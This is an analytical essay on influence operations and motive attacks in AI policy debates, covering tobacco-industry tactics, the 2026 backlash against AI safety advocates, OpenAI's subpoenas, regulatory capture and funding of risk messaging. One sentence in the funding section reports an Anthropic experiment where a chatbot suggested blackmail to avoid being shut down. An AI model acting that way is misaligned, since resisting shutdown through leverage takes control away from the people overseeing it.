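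Many weak arguments about AI could spread this way. A post saying that AI will kill everyone by Christmas will attract people who want to mock it, people who half agree with it, and people who think mocking it is irresponsible. A post explaining why it is hard to specify a goal for a superintelligent system will mostly attract people who already know. Exaggerated figures for data centres' water use could have become popular in the same way. In each case, the weak argument would crowd out the strong one even if every AI company stayed silent.

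When a bad argument about AI becomes famous, the default explanation should therefore be that it spread without help. Showing otherwise would take the kind of evidence that exists for John Doomer, such as a payment, a leaked plan or an admission. An AI company would benefit just as much if the argument had spread by itself, so the benefit alone doesn't show that the company promoted it.

Even proof of payment doesn't show how much difference the money made. If a foolish post has two million views, and a company's contractors supplied 20,000 of them, the company has acted dishonestly, but the post would have been famous anyway. But early help can matter more than its size suggests, since a few hundred shares in the first hour may decide whether a post spreads widely. To measure that effect, researchers would need a record of who shared the post and when, which social media companies have but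 outsiders often don't.

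## How critics are discredited and divided

Even a strong argument from a critic with no foolish allies can lose the public's attention if people start talking about the critic instead. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company and warns that its models could help amateurs build a weapon. The company could answer by publishing tests that show the models give little help. Or a friend of the company could tell reporters that the researcher's new job depends on a grant from a billionaire who owns a rival firm. If the reporters follow that up, their stories will be about the billionaire, the grant and the researcher's friends. Fewer people will then be thinking about whether the models are safe, even though nobody has shown that they are.

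The researcher's motives make no difference to the result of an experiment that others can repeat. But if the warning rests on the researcher's memory of private meetings, listeners are relying on the researcher's honesty and ought to know about the grant, though hearing from other witnesses would help them more. When Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a public argument in September 2026, two of the company's safety researchers echoed Coxon's account, according to Fortune (2026), and one called it "broadly accurate".

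In a 2018 study, Ralph Barnes and four colleagues showed people scientific claims with criticism of the evidence, of the scientist, or of both. Attacking the scientist did about as much damage to a claim as attacking the evidence, and alleging a conflict of interest did about as much damage as alleging fraud. This is partly reasonable, since the participants couldn't check the science and had to decide whom to trust. But it means someone who can't refute a claim can often do as much damage by attacking the person who made it.

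A company that attacks a critic's motives invites questions about its own, so it helps if somebody else makes the attack. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how the industry and its allies argued over recent British legislation, found that no manufacturer questioned the motives of public health advocates, but that a think tank did, calling them "mendacious fanatics". In the United States, the consulting firm Berman and Company ran a campaign called Big Green Radicals against environmental groups, including the Sierra Club. Policy Options quotes one of the firm's consultants saying that the money came from companies and foundations that had seen the firm's earlier attacks on the Humane Society and wanted a similar campaign for their own industry. The firm's founder, Richard Berman, promised donors "total anonymity", which kept readers from examining the donors' motives.

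### Duchin's four kinds of activist

Ronald Duchin co-founded Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, a Washington firm that kept files on activist groups for large companies. In a 1991 speech to American cattle ranchers, "Take an Activist Apart and What Do You Have?", he sorted activists into four types. *PR Firms for Hire to Undermine Democracy* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1993) reprints long excerpts from the speech.

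| Type | What Duchin thought they wanted | How he would treat them |
|---|---|---|
| Radicals | To change the whole system, with little interest in winning a single issue | Leave them without allies |
| Opportunists | Attention, followers or a job | Give them "at least the perception of a partial victory" |
| Idealists | A perfect world, with nothing to gain for themselves | Educate them, for example by showing that their position harms other people |
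| Realists | Practical changes within the system | Negotiate with them before anyone else |

Duchin worried most about the credibility of the idealists, because the press and public readily believe people who have nothing to gain. He thought some idealists, such as churches, would have to change their minds and become realists if a company could show that their position was unjust to somebody. Companies would then reach an agreement with the realists, the public would accept it as the sensible solution, and "the credibility of the radicals will be lost".

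Suppose a waste company wants to build an incinerator. A national environmental group asks for better filters, while a neighbourhood group says that no filter will make the smoke safe. The company agrees to the filters and announces the deal beside the national group's president. The neighbours now look unreasonable, although nobody has tested whether the filters work and the deal is not evidence against the neighbours' claim.

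Much of Duchin's advice is ordinary negotiation, and an agreement with realists may be a good one. The newsletter campaigned against polluters, and its summary of the speech was harsher than the speech itself. Its summary described isolating the radicals and co-opting the realists, but in the excerpts Duchin spoke of working and cooperating with realists. His scheme does have a serious gap, because it sorts people by how a company can handle them and has no category for a critic who is correct.

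In 2002 an Australian researcher, Stacy Carter, accused the firm of infiltrating campaign groups for its tobacco clients and preparing attacks on leading opponents of smoking. Duchin told BBC News (*Tobacco industry accused of foul practice*, 2002) that the firm had "monitored, but not infiltrated" such groups, and that advising companies that sell a legal product was not immoral.

### Project Sunrise

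One of the firm's clients, Philip Morris, had already planned to divide the anti-smoking movement in much the same way. It started Project Sunrise in 1995 and intended to run it until 2006, to keep both smoking and the company socially acceptable. Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise* quotes a 1996 document in which the company attributed its opponents' strength to their funding, credibility and unity. The company proposed to weaken all three, partly by trying to "Position antis as extremists".

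Joshua Slavitt, a policy director at Philip Morris, wrote in a memo that the anti-smoking movement's rapid growth might keep it from noticing efforts to "accelerate turf wars and exacerbate philosophical schisms". He suggested offering anti-smoking groups money or a partnership to keep cigarettes away from minors. The company could advertise the cooperation if a group accepted, and if the group refused, it could ask why people who claimed to care about children had turned down help. Studies have found that restricting sales to minors does little to reduce smoking among teenagers, so the offer put few sales at risk.

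The company's internal documents show that it carried out part of the plan. Its consultants spent two years gathering information on anti-smoking groups' leaders, funding and priorities. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, a large youth organisation, accepted the company's money for an anti-smoking programme, but many state and local clubs refused after health groups objected. According to an internal presentation, the company should start with local groups next time, since critics would find that harder to "detect and sabotage". The company also funded a nonprofit called the Institute for Youth Development, whose president then published an article headed "Philip Morris, Yes! Campaign for Tobacco Free Kids, No!"

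There is less evidence that the company damaged its critics' reputations. Its files contain draft newspaper articles about the critics' extremism and million-dollar budgets, but newspapers don't seem to have printed them. From 1998 executives knew that outsiders would probably read their documents, so they may have written less down. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the company rose from 23 percent in 1999 to 39 percent in 2000, but the company was also trying to improve its image in other ways, including through charity, so Project Sunrise may not have caused the increase.

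A later deal shows how hard it is to tell a divided movement from a successful one. In 2003 Philip Morris reportedly negotiated with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids over a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The company publicly called this a partnership, to the campaign's dismay, and the bill failed. Congress passed a similar law in 2009 with the company's support. The law let Philip Morris look responsible and gave the campaign the federal regulation that health groups had wanted for years.

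Movements also split without help from a company. *Evidence use in E-cigarettes debates* describes how e-cigarettes broke up an old alliance of health researchers and campaigners in Scotland, because some thought the products would help smokers quit and others feared new harms. One academic said the worst criticism now came from colleagues, who had been "vicious". People who fear extinction from AI and people who study its present harms disagree just as sincerely about what governments should do first.

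Nobody has published an AI company memo like Slavitt's. According to PauseAI, the news site Acutus accused AI safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism" after an attack on Sam Altman's home. But an article that calls people extremists is much weaker evidence of a plan to divide them than a memo proposing one.

### The backlash of September 2026

After Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X began attacking people and groups that warn about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was responsible. Using AI tools, he ran keyword searches, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared per day.

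One line of attack applied the label "doomer cult" to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety donors and researchers. Another connected AI safety with the "woke left", and a third criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. All nine lines of attack had been around for a long time, but they spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation on September 8 and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for pacing AI development.

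Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the AI industry, the White House and their political allies had produced and amplified much of the criticism. He named Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the technology podcast All-In, and two other groups that oppose AI regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. But he also found that people with no known industry ties, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had posted heavily. A few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype, a message AI companies would be unlikely to fund.

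Johnston chose the accounts because they had taken part, so his sample can't show how much of the backlash came from the industry. Suppose 5,000 accounts joined in and 50 of them had industry ties. A researcher looking for the most prominent attackers might find 60 accounts, 30 of them with ties. Half the sample would have industry ties, compared with 1 percent of all the accounts that joined in. Those 30 accounts might still have received most of the views, which would matter more than their number. To find out, a researcher would need a random sample of all the posts on the subject and the number of people who saw each one.

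The timing is also weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's message had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, so anybody with strong opinions about AI was likely to post that week. Supporters of AI safety probably posted much more than usual too. Criticism would have surged even if nobody had organised it. Several accounts using the same unusual phrase within minutes of each other, or a contractor's written instructions, would be stronger evidence.

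Some of the nine categories are not attacks on anybody. One is the argument that existing liability law makes new AI regulation unnecessary. People can check and dispute that policy claim, and counting it as part of a smear exaggerates the extent of the smear.

Johnston thought the effort was working in many ways, and cited as evidence that the White House had shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But he had also listed the White House among those spreading the message, so sharing the post can't count both as part of the campaign and as evidence that the campaign had persuaded someone.

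The analysis shows that several organisations with a stake in light regulation were among the loudest critics of AI safety groups that month. Most of them advocated openly, posting under their own names. Johnston also has a stake, since he runs a group that campaigns against AI companies. He acknowledged that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public, and wrote that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

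### OpenAI's subpoenas

Johnston himself had faced questions from OpenAI. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing to stop it from becoming a for-profit company, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas suggested that Musk might be behind the company's critics. They weren't an influence operation, because OpenAI acted openly.

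thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the nine requests sent to Nathan Calvin of Encode. Several were about Musk, such as whether he had helped to found Encode or given it money. Others went much further. One asked for the source, amount and date of all Encode's funding. Another asked for all documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblowers that Encode supported and that was still before the legislature.

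Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave several reasons:

- Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its own funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved.
- Other groups had campaigned against the restructuring, which raised the same question about them.
- Lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents at first and then negotiate a smaller set.
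- OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only proposed changes to fit it with other standards.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. It had accused him in court of harassing the company, and it still called his suit part of a "pattern of harassment" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). But Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, replied that Encode's brief had already included information about its funding. He added that at least three of the other groups had filed no brief in the case, and that all the groups he discussed had publicly criticised Musk. Page wasn't neutral either, since he had worked with several of the groups against the restructuring.

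In August 2025 a magistrate judge also complained that OpenAI was seeking too much material on Musk's offer to buy the company. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that the judge then blocked further demands on that subject for the time being. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had meant to intimidate the nonprofits.

The subpoenas burdened small organisations even though OpenAI got few of the documents it requested. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Encode, which had three employees, avoided a bill of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars only because lawyers worked for free. Johnston's group, The Midas Project, had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI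 and Musk. His sources had included former OpenAI employees who spoke in confidence, and people like them might hesitate to talk to a group that could be forced to hand over its messages.

Calvin believes that OpenAI wanted to intimidate its critics. The technology journalist Timothy Lee suggested that the company might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. The lawsuit alone doesn't easily explain the request about SB 53, but the request doesn't show who at OpenAI wanted it or why. Joshua Achiam, who led an OpenAI team that works on the company's mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

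Coverage of the subpoenas mostly favored the nonprofits and hurt OpenAI's reputation, but it also left less room for the nonprofits' argument. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another recipient, had been asking what would happen to the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. She told Field that "you end up with a story about the subpoenas" instead of one about what was at stake.

### When it is fair to ask about a critic

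Critics of AI companies ask for the public's trust, so the public is entitled to know who pays them. Asking whether Musk funds a group that opposes OpenAI is fair, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered, joking that he wished Musk did. Demanding his communications with journalists and congressional offices was much less reasonable, because they would have shown whom he talked to but little more about who paid him.

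An accuser should also have evidence before alleging a hidden sponsor. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025, Kwon and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. A grant record would support such a charge. People can oppose OpenAI's restructuring for the same reasons as Musk without ever having spoken to him, so a shared opinion is not evidence of sponsorship.

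The same standard should apply to AI safety groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where advocates discussed how to spread the message that AI could wipe out humankind. If everyone there had posted similar warnings the following week, a chart of their posts would have looked much like Johnston's chart of the backlash. Anyone who would consider those posts sincere has to accept that some of the people who attacked Coxon were sincere too.

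Campaigners sometimes attack the motives of critics on their own side instead of checking their claims. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher, had testified in favour of smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he began to criticise anti-smoking groups for exaggerating how quickly secondhand smoke harms the heart. He writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that other advocates called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from a tobacco policy email list. His criticism was about published studies, so his accusers could have checked it against those studies regardless of who was paying him.

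## When warning about a risk serves the company or funder behind it

People who warn about AI can also have something to gain. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised the statement. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, who called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

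People who make this accusation may mean any of three things:

- Talk of extinction advertises how powerful AI is and distracts people from the harm it already does.
- Warnings lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.
- Companies promote one risk, such as losing to China, so that people will put up with the others.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Two companies might both talk about danger when one wants licensing rules to keep out competitors and the other wants no rules at all.

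Even if these claims are true, they don't make a warning false. A signature from someone who stands to profit is weak evidence, so it matters who else signed. One signer was Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, mainly so that he could speak freely, and who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. A critic can also challenge the argument itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step from an AI that rapidly improves itself, through superintelligence, to a machine whose goals are lethal to people.

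### The distraction argument

Most accusations that extinction warnings distract people have appeared in interviews and opinion pieces, including a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned them into a formal argument:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
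2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the premises are true. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were executives in many other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down.

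The evidence on politicians is mixed. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues think this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming rather than the loss of local habitats.

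Even if all four effects were real, people might pay more attention to every AI risk at once. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there would be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That seems right about the version they tested, but combining four effects in one premise made the argument easier to refute. A critic who dropped the claims about investment and executives could still argue that the British summit used up ministers' time. Even if attention to present harms grew after 2023, it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The paper discloses that one of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk.

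Groups that study present harms do not seem to have lost their funding. In August 2023, after the extinction statement made headlines, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to DAIR and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

Companies can also benefit from the argument that warnings about future AI distract from current problems. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved attention and that many predictions about future AI were speculative. Meta was building advanced models that rules on catastrophic risk might have covered. But Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, made a similar argument while attacking the people who invest in AI companies, so the argument's usefulness to Meta doesn't show that Meta was behind it.

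### What extinction headlines did to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

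The extinction headlines did make people slightly more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause that kind of harm rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines had also distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, should have fallen. Those ratings changed as follows, compared with the control group:

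| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce a few striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 had an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

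That fall is the only result that supports the distraction argument. It did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each about every harm instead of only one. Based on Study 3's figures, a real fall of more than about 0.2 of a point is unlikely. The paper's title is still stronger than its results justify. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

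Participants read a few headlines once, so the experiments can't rule out an effect from years of coverage. They also measured worry, not how people divide their time. A senator may be as worried as ever about biased hiring software and still spend the month's only AI hearing on superintelligence. Researchers have limited time too. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) criticizes AI safety researchers for concentrating on misuse and extinction and giving less attention to jobs. It cites a finding that advertisements for freelance writing and coding work fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared. The criticism could be right even if extinction headlines don't distract anyone else.

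Warnings of extinction may not have gripped the public enough to distract it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a foundation that tries to raise concern about AI, found that these warnings had not led to lasting public action. People became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether talk of extinction attracts customers or investors. The industry's behaviour suggests such talk doesn't help most companies, since super PACs with money from AI investors attack people who give these warnings, calling them "doomers". Anthropic could be an exception because it presents itself as the careful company.

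### Rules that only large companies can meet

The same super PACs accuse AI safety groups of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The economist George Stigler set out the idea behind this charge in 1971, arguing that established companies may welcome strict regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork. That would be 0.1 percent of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but half of sales for a start-up that sells $20 million. The large company might support the law even if the tests were useless.

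*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may instead expose it to regulatory capture. The danger is greater where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the industry.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block competition from free open-source models, which anyone can download and use. Ng is a computer scientist who runs an AI education company and invests in start-ups. He compares the AI companies to oil companies, which he says spent years spreading fear of nuclear power. Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he disagrees with them. He does not name any of the AI companies he accuses or cite a document.

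In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A law that is too weak or too strict can therefore be a case of capture. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank leaders. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

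Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had little to protect because they had not yet made a commercial success of their products. The other thought regulation could hardly add to the barrier to entry when training a single model costs a billion dollars. The sample was small and not random. AI companies have also found many more paying customers since then, which weakens the first expert's argument.

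Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some people who allege capture. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which would benefit if the public came to see safety rules as a plot by its portfolio companies' larger rivals.

Companies' requests to governments are better evidence than guesses about their motives. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, collected several of them, and others are on the public record:

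- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. The next month, *Time* reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act.
- Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the act, and the final law largely did so.
- Anthropic argued in 2024 that the science of AI testing was so young that California should not "legislate too prescriptively, too early". After lawmakers amended SB 1047, the company said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.
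- The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exemptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047.

Google and the AI Alliance asked for the opposite of what Ng alleges. SB 1047 also gave companies that had warned of catastrophe a chance to accept binding rules that would have spared most small developers. The AI Now Institute notes that large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might". Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

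Altman's licensing proposal is the best evidence for the charge that risk warnings serve the companies behind them, because a licence could have shut out smaller rivals, depending on its terms. A subtler version of the charge could apply to Anthropic, which funds Public First Action. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would require little change from them but force competitors to catch up. A law requiring AI companies to publish safety policies would benefit Anthropic in this way, but it would be regulatory capture only if it also harmed the public.

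### Safety tests as a reason not to regulate

Yew and Judge are more concerned about companies that use safety work to avoid binding rules. They think this can happen with AI evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, in roughly four steps:

1. A company promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.
2. It describes the tests as rigorous, so the promise looks reliable.
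3. It describes the science of testing as too young to support binding law.
4. It pays for more research on testing, which makes the voluntary promise look more respectable.

OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent", and later described its own evaluations as "science-backed". When Anthropic introduced its safety policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude". Britain's AI safety institute often keeps its test results private, so government testing doesn't always give the public an independent check.

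Both descriptions of the tests could be honest, since a test can be worth running even if it is too unreliable for regulation to depend on it alone. Yew and Judge do not say that the tests are useless, and they do not base their case on what companies secretly intended. But their examples show that an argument about young science can be selective. If the tests are immature, a government could delay regulation, but it could also require companies to run more tests and publish the results, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

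Yew and Judge make a similar point about privacy tools. Google told the EU that these tools would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to training data. The tools may protect people's privacy but also make it harder for a regulator to find out what data a company used.

Accusations of capture become impossible to disprove if critics treat a company's support for a law as proof that it wants to shut out competitors, and its opposition as proof that it wants to escape oversight. The terms of the law are a better guide than the company's position, especially who would bear the costs and whether anyone outside the company could enforce it.

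*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a broader study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major AI events and compared the AI industry with tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that companies used a tactic, but Snowdon's objection about missing comparison groups applies to this study too.

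### Replacing one risk with another

A company that can't persuade people its product is safe may be able to persuade them that something else is more dangerous. In AI policy, that is most often China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safety rules and winning the AI race. Written out in full, the argument for dropping a rule has four premises:

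1. If China leads in AI, the harm to Americans will be very great.
2. The rule would slow American companies down.
3. The delay would be long enough for China to take the lead.
4. The harm from losing the lead would be greater than the harm the rule prevents.

People often leave out the third and fourth premises, although the argument fails without them. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, for example, asserts that constraining AI development would mean losing the race to China, without identifying a rule or estimating the delay it would cause. A rule against chatbots flirting with children would hardly affect who builds the best models, while a five-year ban on training new models probably would.

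Grantmakers at a technology foundation told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly use the race with China to argue against regulation when they talk to policymakers. They lobby openly, unlike the influencer campaign about Chinese AI, which hid its sponsor. Concern about China doesn't always favour the industry, since the export controls that Public First Action supports stop American companies from selling some of their best chips there. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger rules.

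Companies can also draw attention away from a risk that is expensive to fix and toward one that is cheap to fix. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, while neglecting inequality and the effect of AI on workers. The researcher added that police, military and surveillance uses of AI are ignored because so much of the discussion is about text and images. This is one person's view, but the incentive is clear. A company can make its pictures more representative without giving up many customers, but it may have to give up many if it stops selling to the police.

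Futurism suspects that OpenAI campaigned for its own child safety measure to head off stricter state laws. Even if that were true, chatbots could still endanger children, and voters would need to judge whether OpenAI's measure protects children as well as the alternatives.

### Who pays for warnings about AI

Wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging universities, governments and other institutions to take extinction from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Two of the most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, so they could profit from rules that suit the company. But this kind of giving began years before Anthropic's founding in 2021, so the investments can't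 have been the original reason for it.

Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger figure. It claims that the effective altruism movement spent $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). That total includes left-of-centre political causes and general grantmaking, so it is a poor measure of spending on warnings about AI.

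More of the money now goes to video creators. FLI has funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme in 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid for one YouTube collaboration that got 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that got 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total.

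The funding has not produced complete agreement. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". But creators have their own reasons to prefer alarming material. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

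Some people who worry about AI are uneasy about these relationships too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

### Is Humans First astroturf?

Humans First campaigns against the political influence of large AI companies. Two CAIS employees, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California in January 2026 after months of talks with Joe Allen, who had covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement, with a conservative wing led by Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who helped organise the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021.

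That month, about 75 people came to a Humans First meeting in a New York church. During the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay on X by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel that called the group a front for effective altruists. Sacks's post got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Schachtel argued in The Dossier that the founders had omitted their jobs at CAIS from Humans First's publicity and recruited Allen to make a left-wing project look conservative.

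An organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, confirmed to NBC News that CAIS had incubated Humans First and lent it money. Allen denied that anyone had "head-hunted and stooged" him. CAIS rejected the idea that effective altruists were behind the project, writing that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better".

In April the group became an openly conservative organisation under Kremer, but the accusations continued. The Daily Wire questioned whether it was really conservative, citing organisers with left-wing backgrounds and its use of software made for progressive campaigns. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not donated to CAIS for several years. She told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and declined to say how large the loan was.

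Humans First's accusers also have interests. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, which opposes AI regulation. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that Humans First had posted AI-generated pictures of protesters. The firm's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Spitfire News reports that Anthropic was among the 11 companies whose money Humans First asked politicians to refuse. A group set up to help Anthropic would be unlikely to make that request.

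### Applying the three tests

The main efforts to promote AI risks compare as follows on the three tests for an influence operation:

| Effort | Hidden sponsor? | Hidden coordination? | False identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 extinction statement | No | No | No |
| Companies' signed submissions to governments | No | No | No |
| FLI's creator programme | Only if a video leaves out the funding | Partly | No |
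| Published grants to AI safety groups | No | Partly | No |
| Humans First | Partly, at its launch | Partly | No |

FLI runs its programme under its own name, but if a creator doesn't mention the money, the sponsor is hidden from viewers, as it was in the influencer campaign about China. The Inquirer reported no case of a creator concealing the funding. Even if each video discloses it, someone who sees several in a week may not realise that one organisation paid for them all.

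Grants raise the same problem for lawmakers. Suppose five nonprofits urge a senator to support a bill, and all five depend on Coefficient Giving. The senator shouldn't treat them as five independent experts or as a single voice, because a foundation can fund people who already share its views without telling them what to say. The senator would learn most by asking whether any of them had ever opposed something the funder wanted.

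Humans First did not publicise its connection to CAIS when it launched, although an organiser confirmed it within days of the accusation. People who attended its early events thinking it was a grassroots movement deserved to know that a professional nonprofit had created and funded it. In that respect it resembled the National Smokers Alliance, which also organised people with real grievances, though CAIS had no product to sell and the known funding is much smaller. The charge of false identity is weak because Kremer and Allen were well-known figures on the right long before the group existed.

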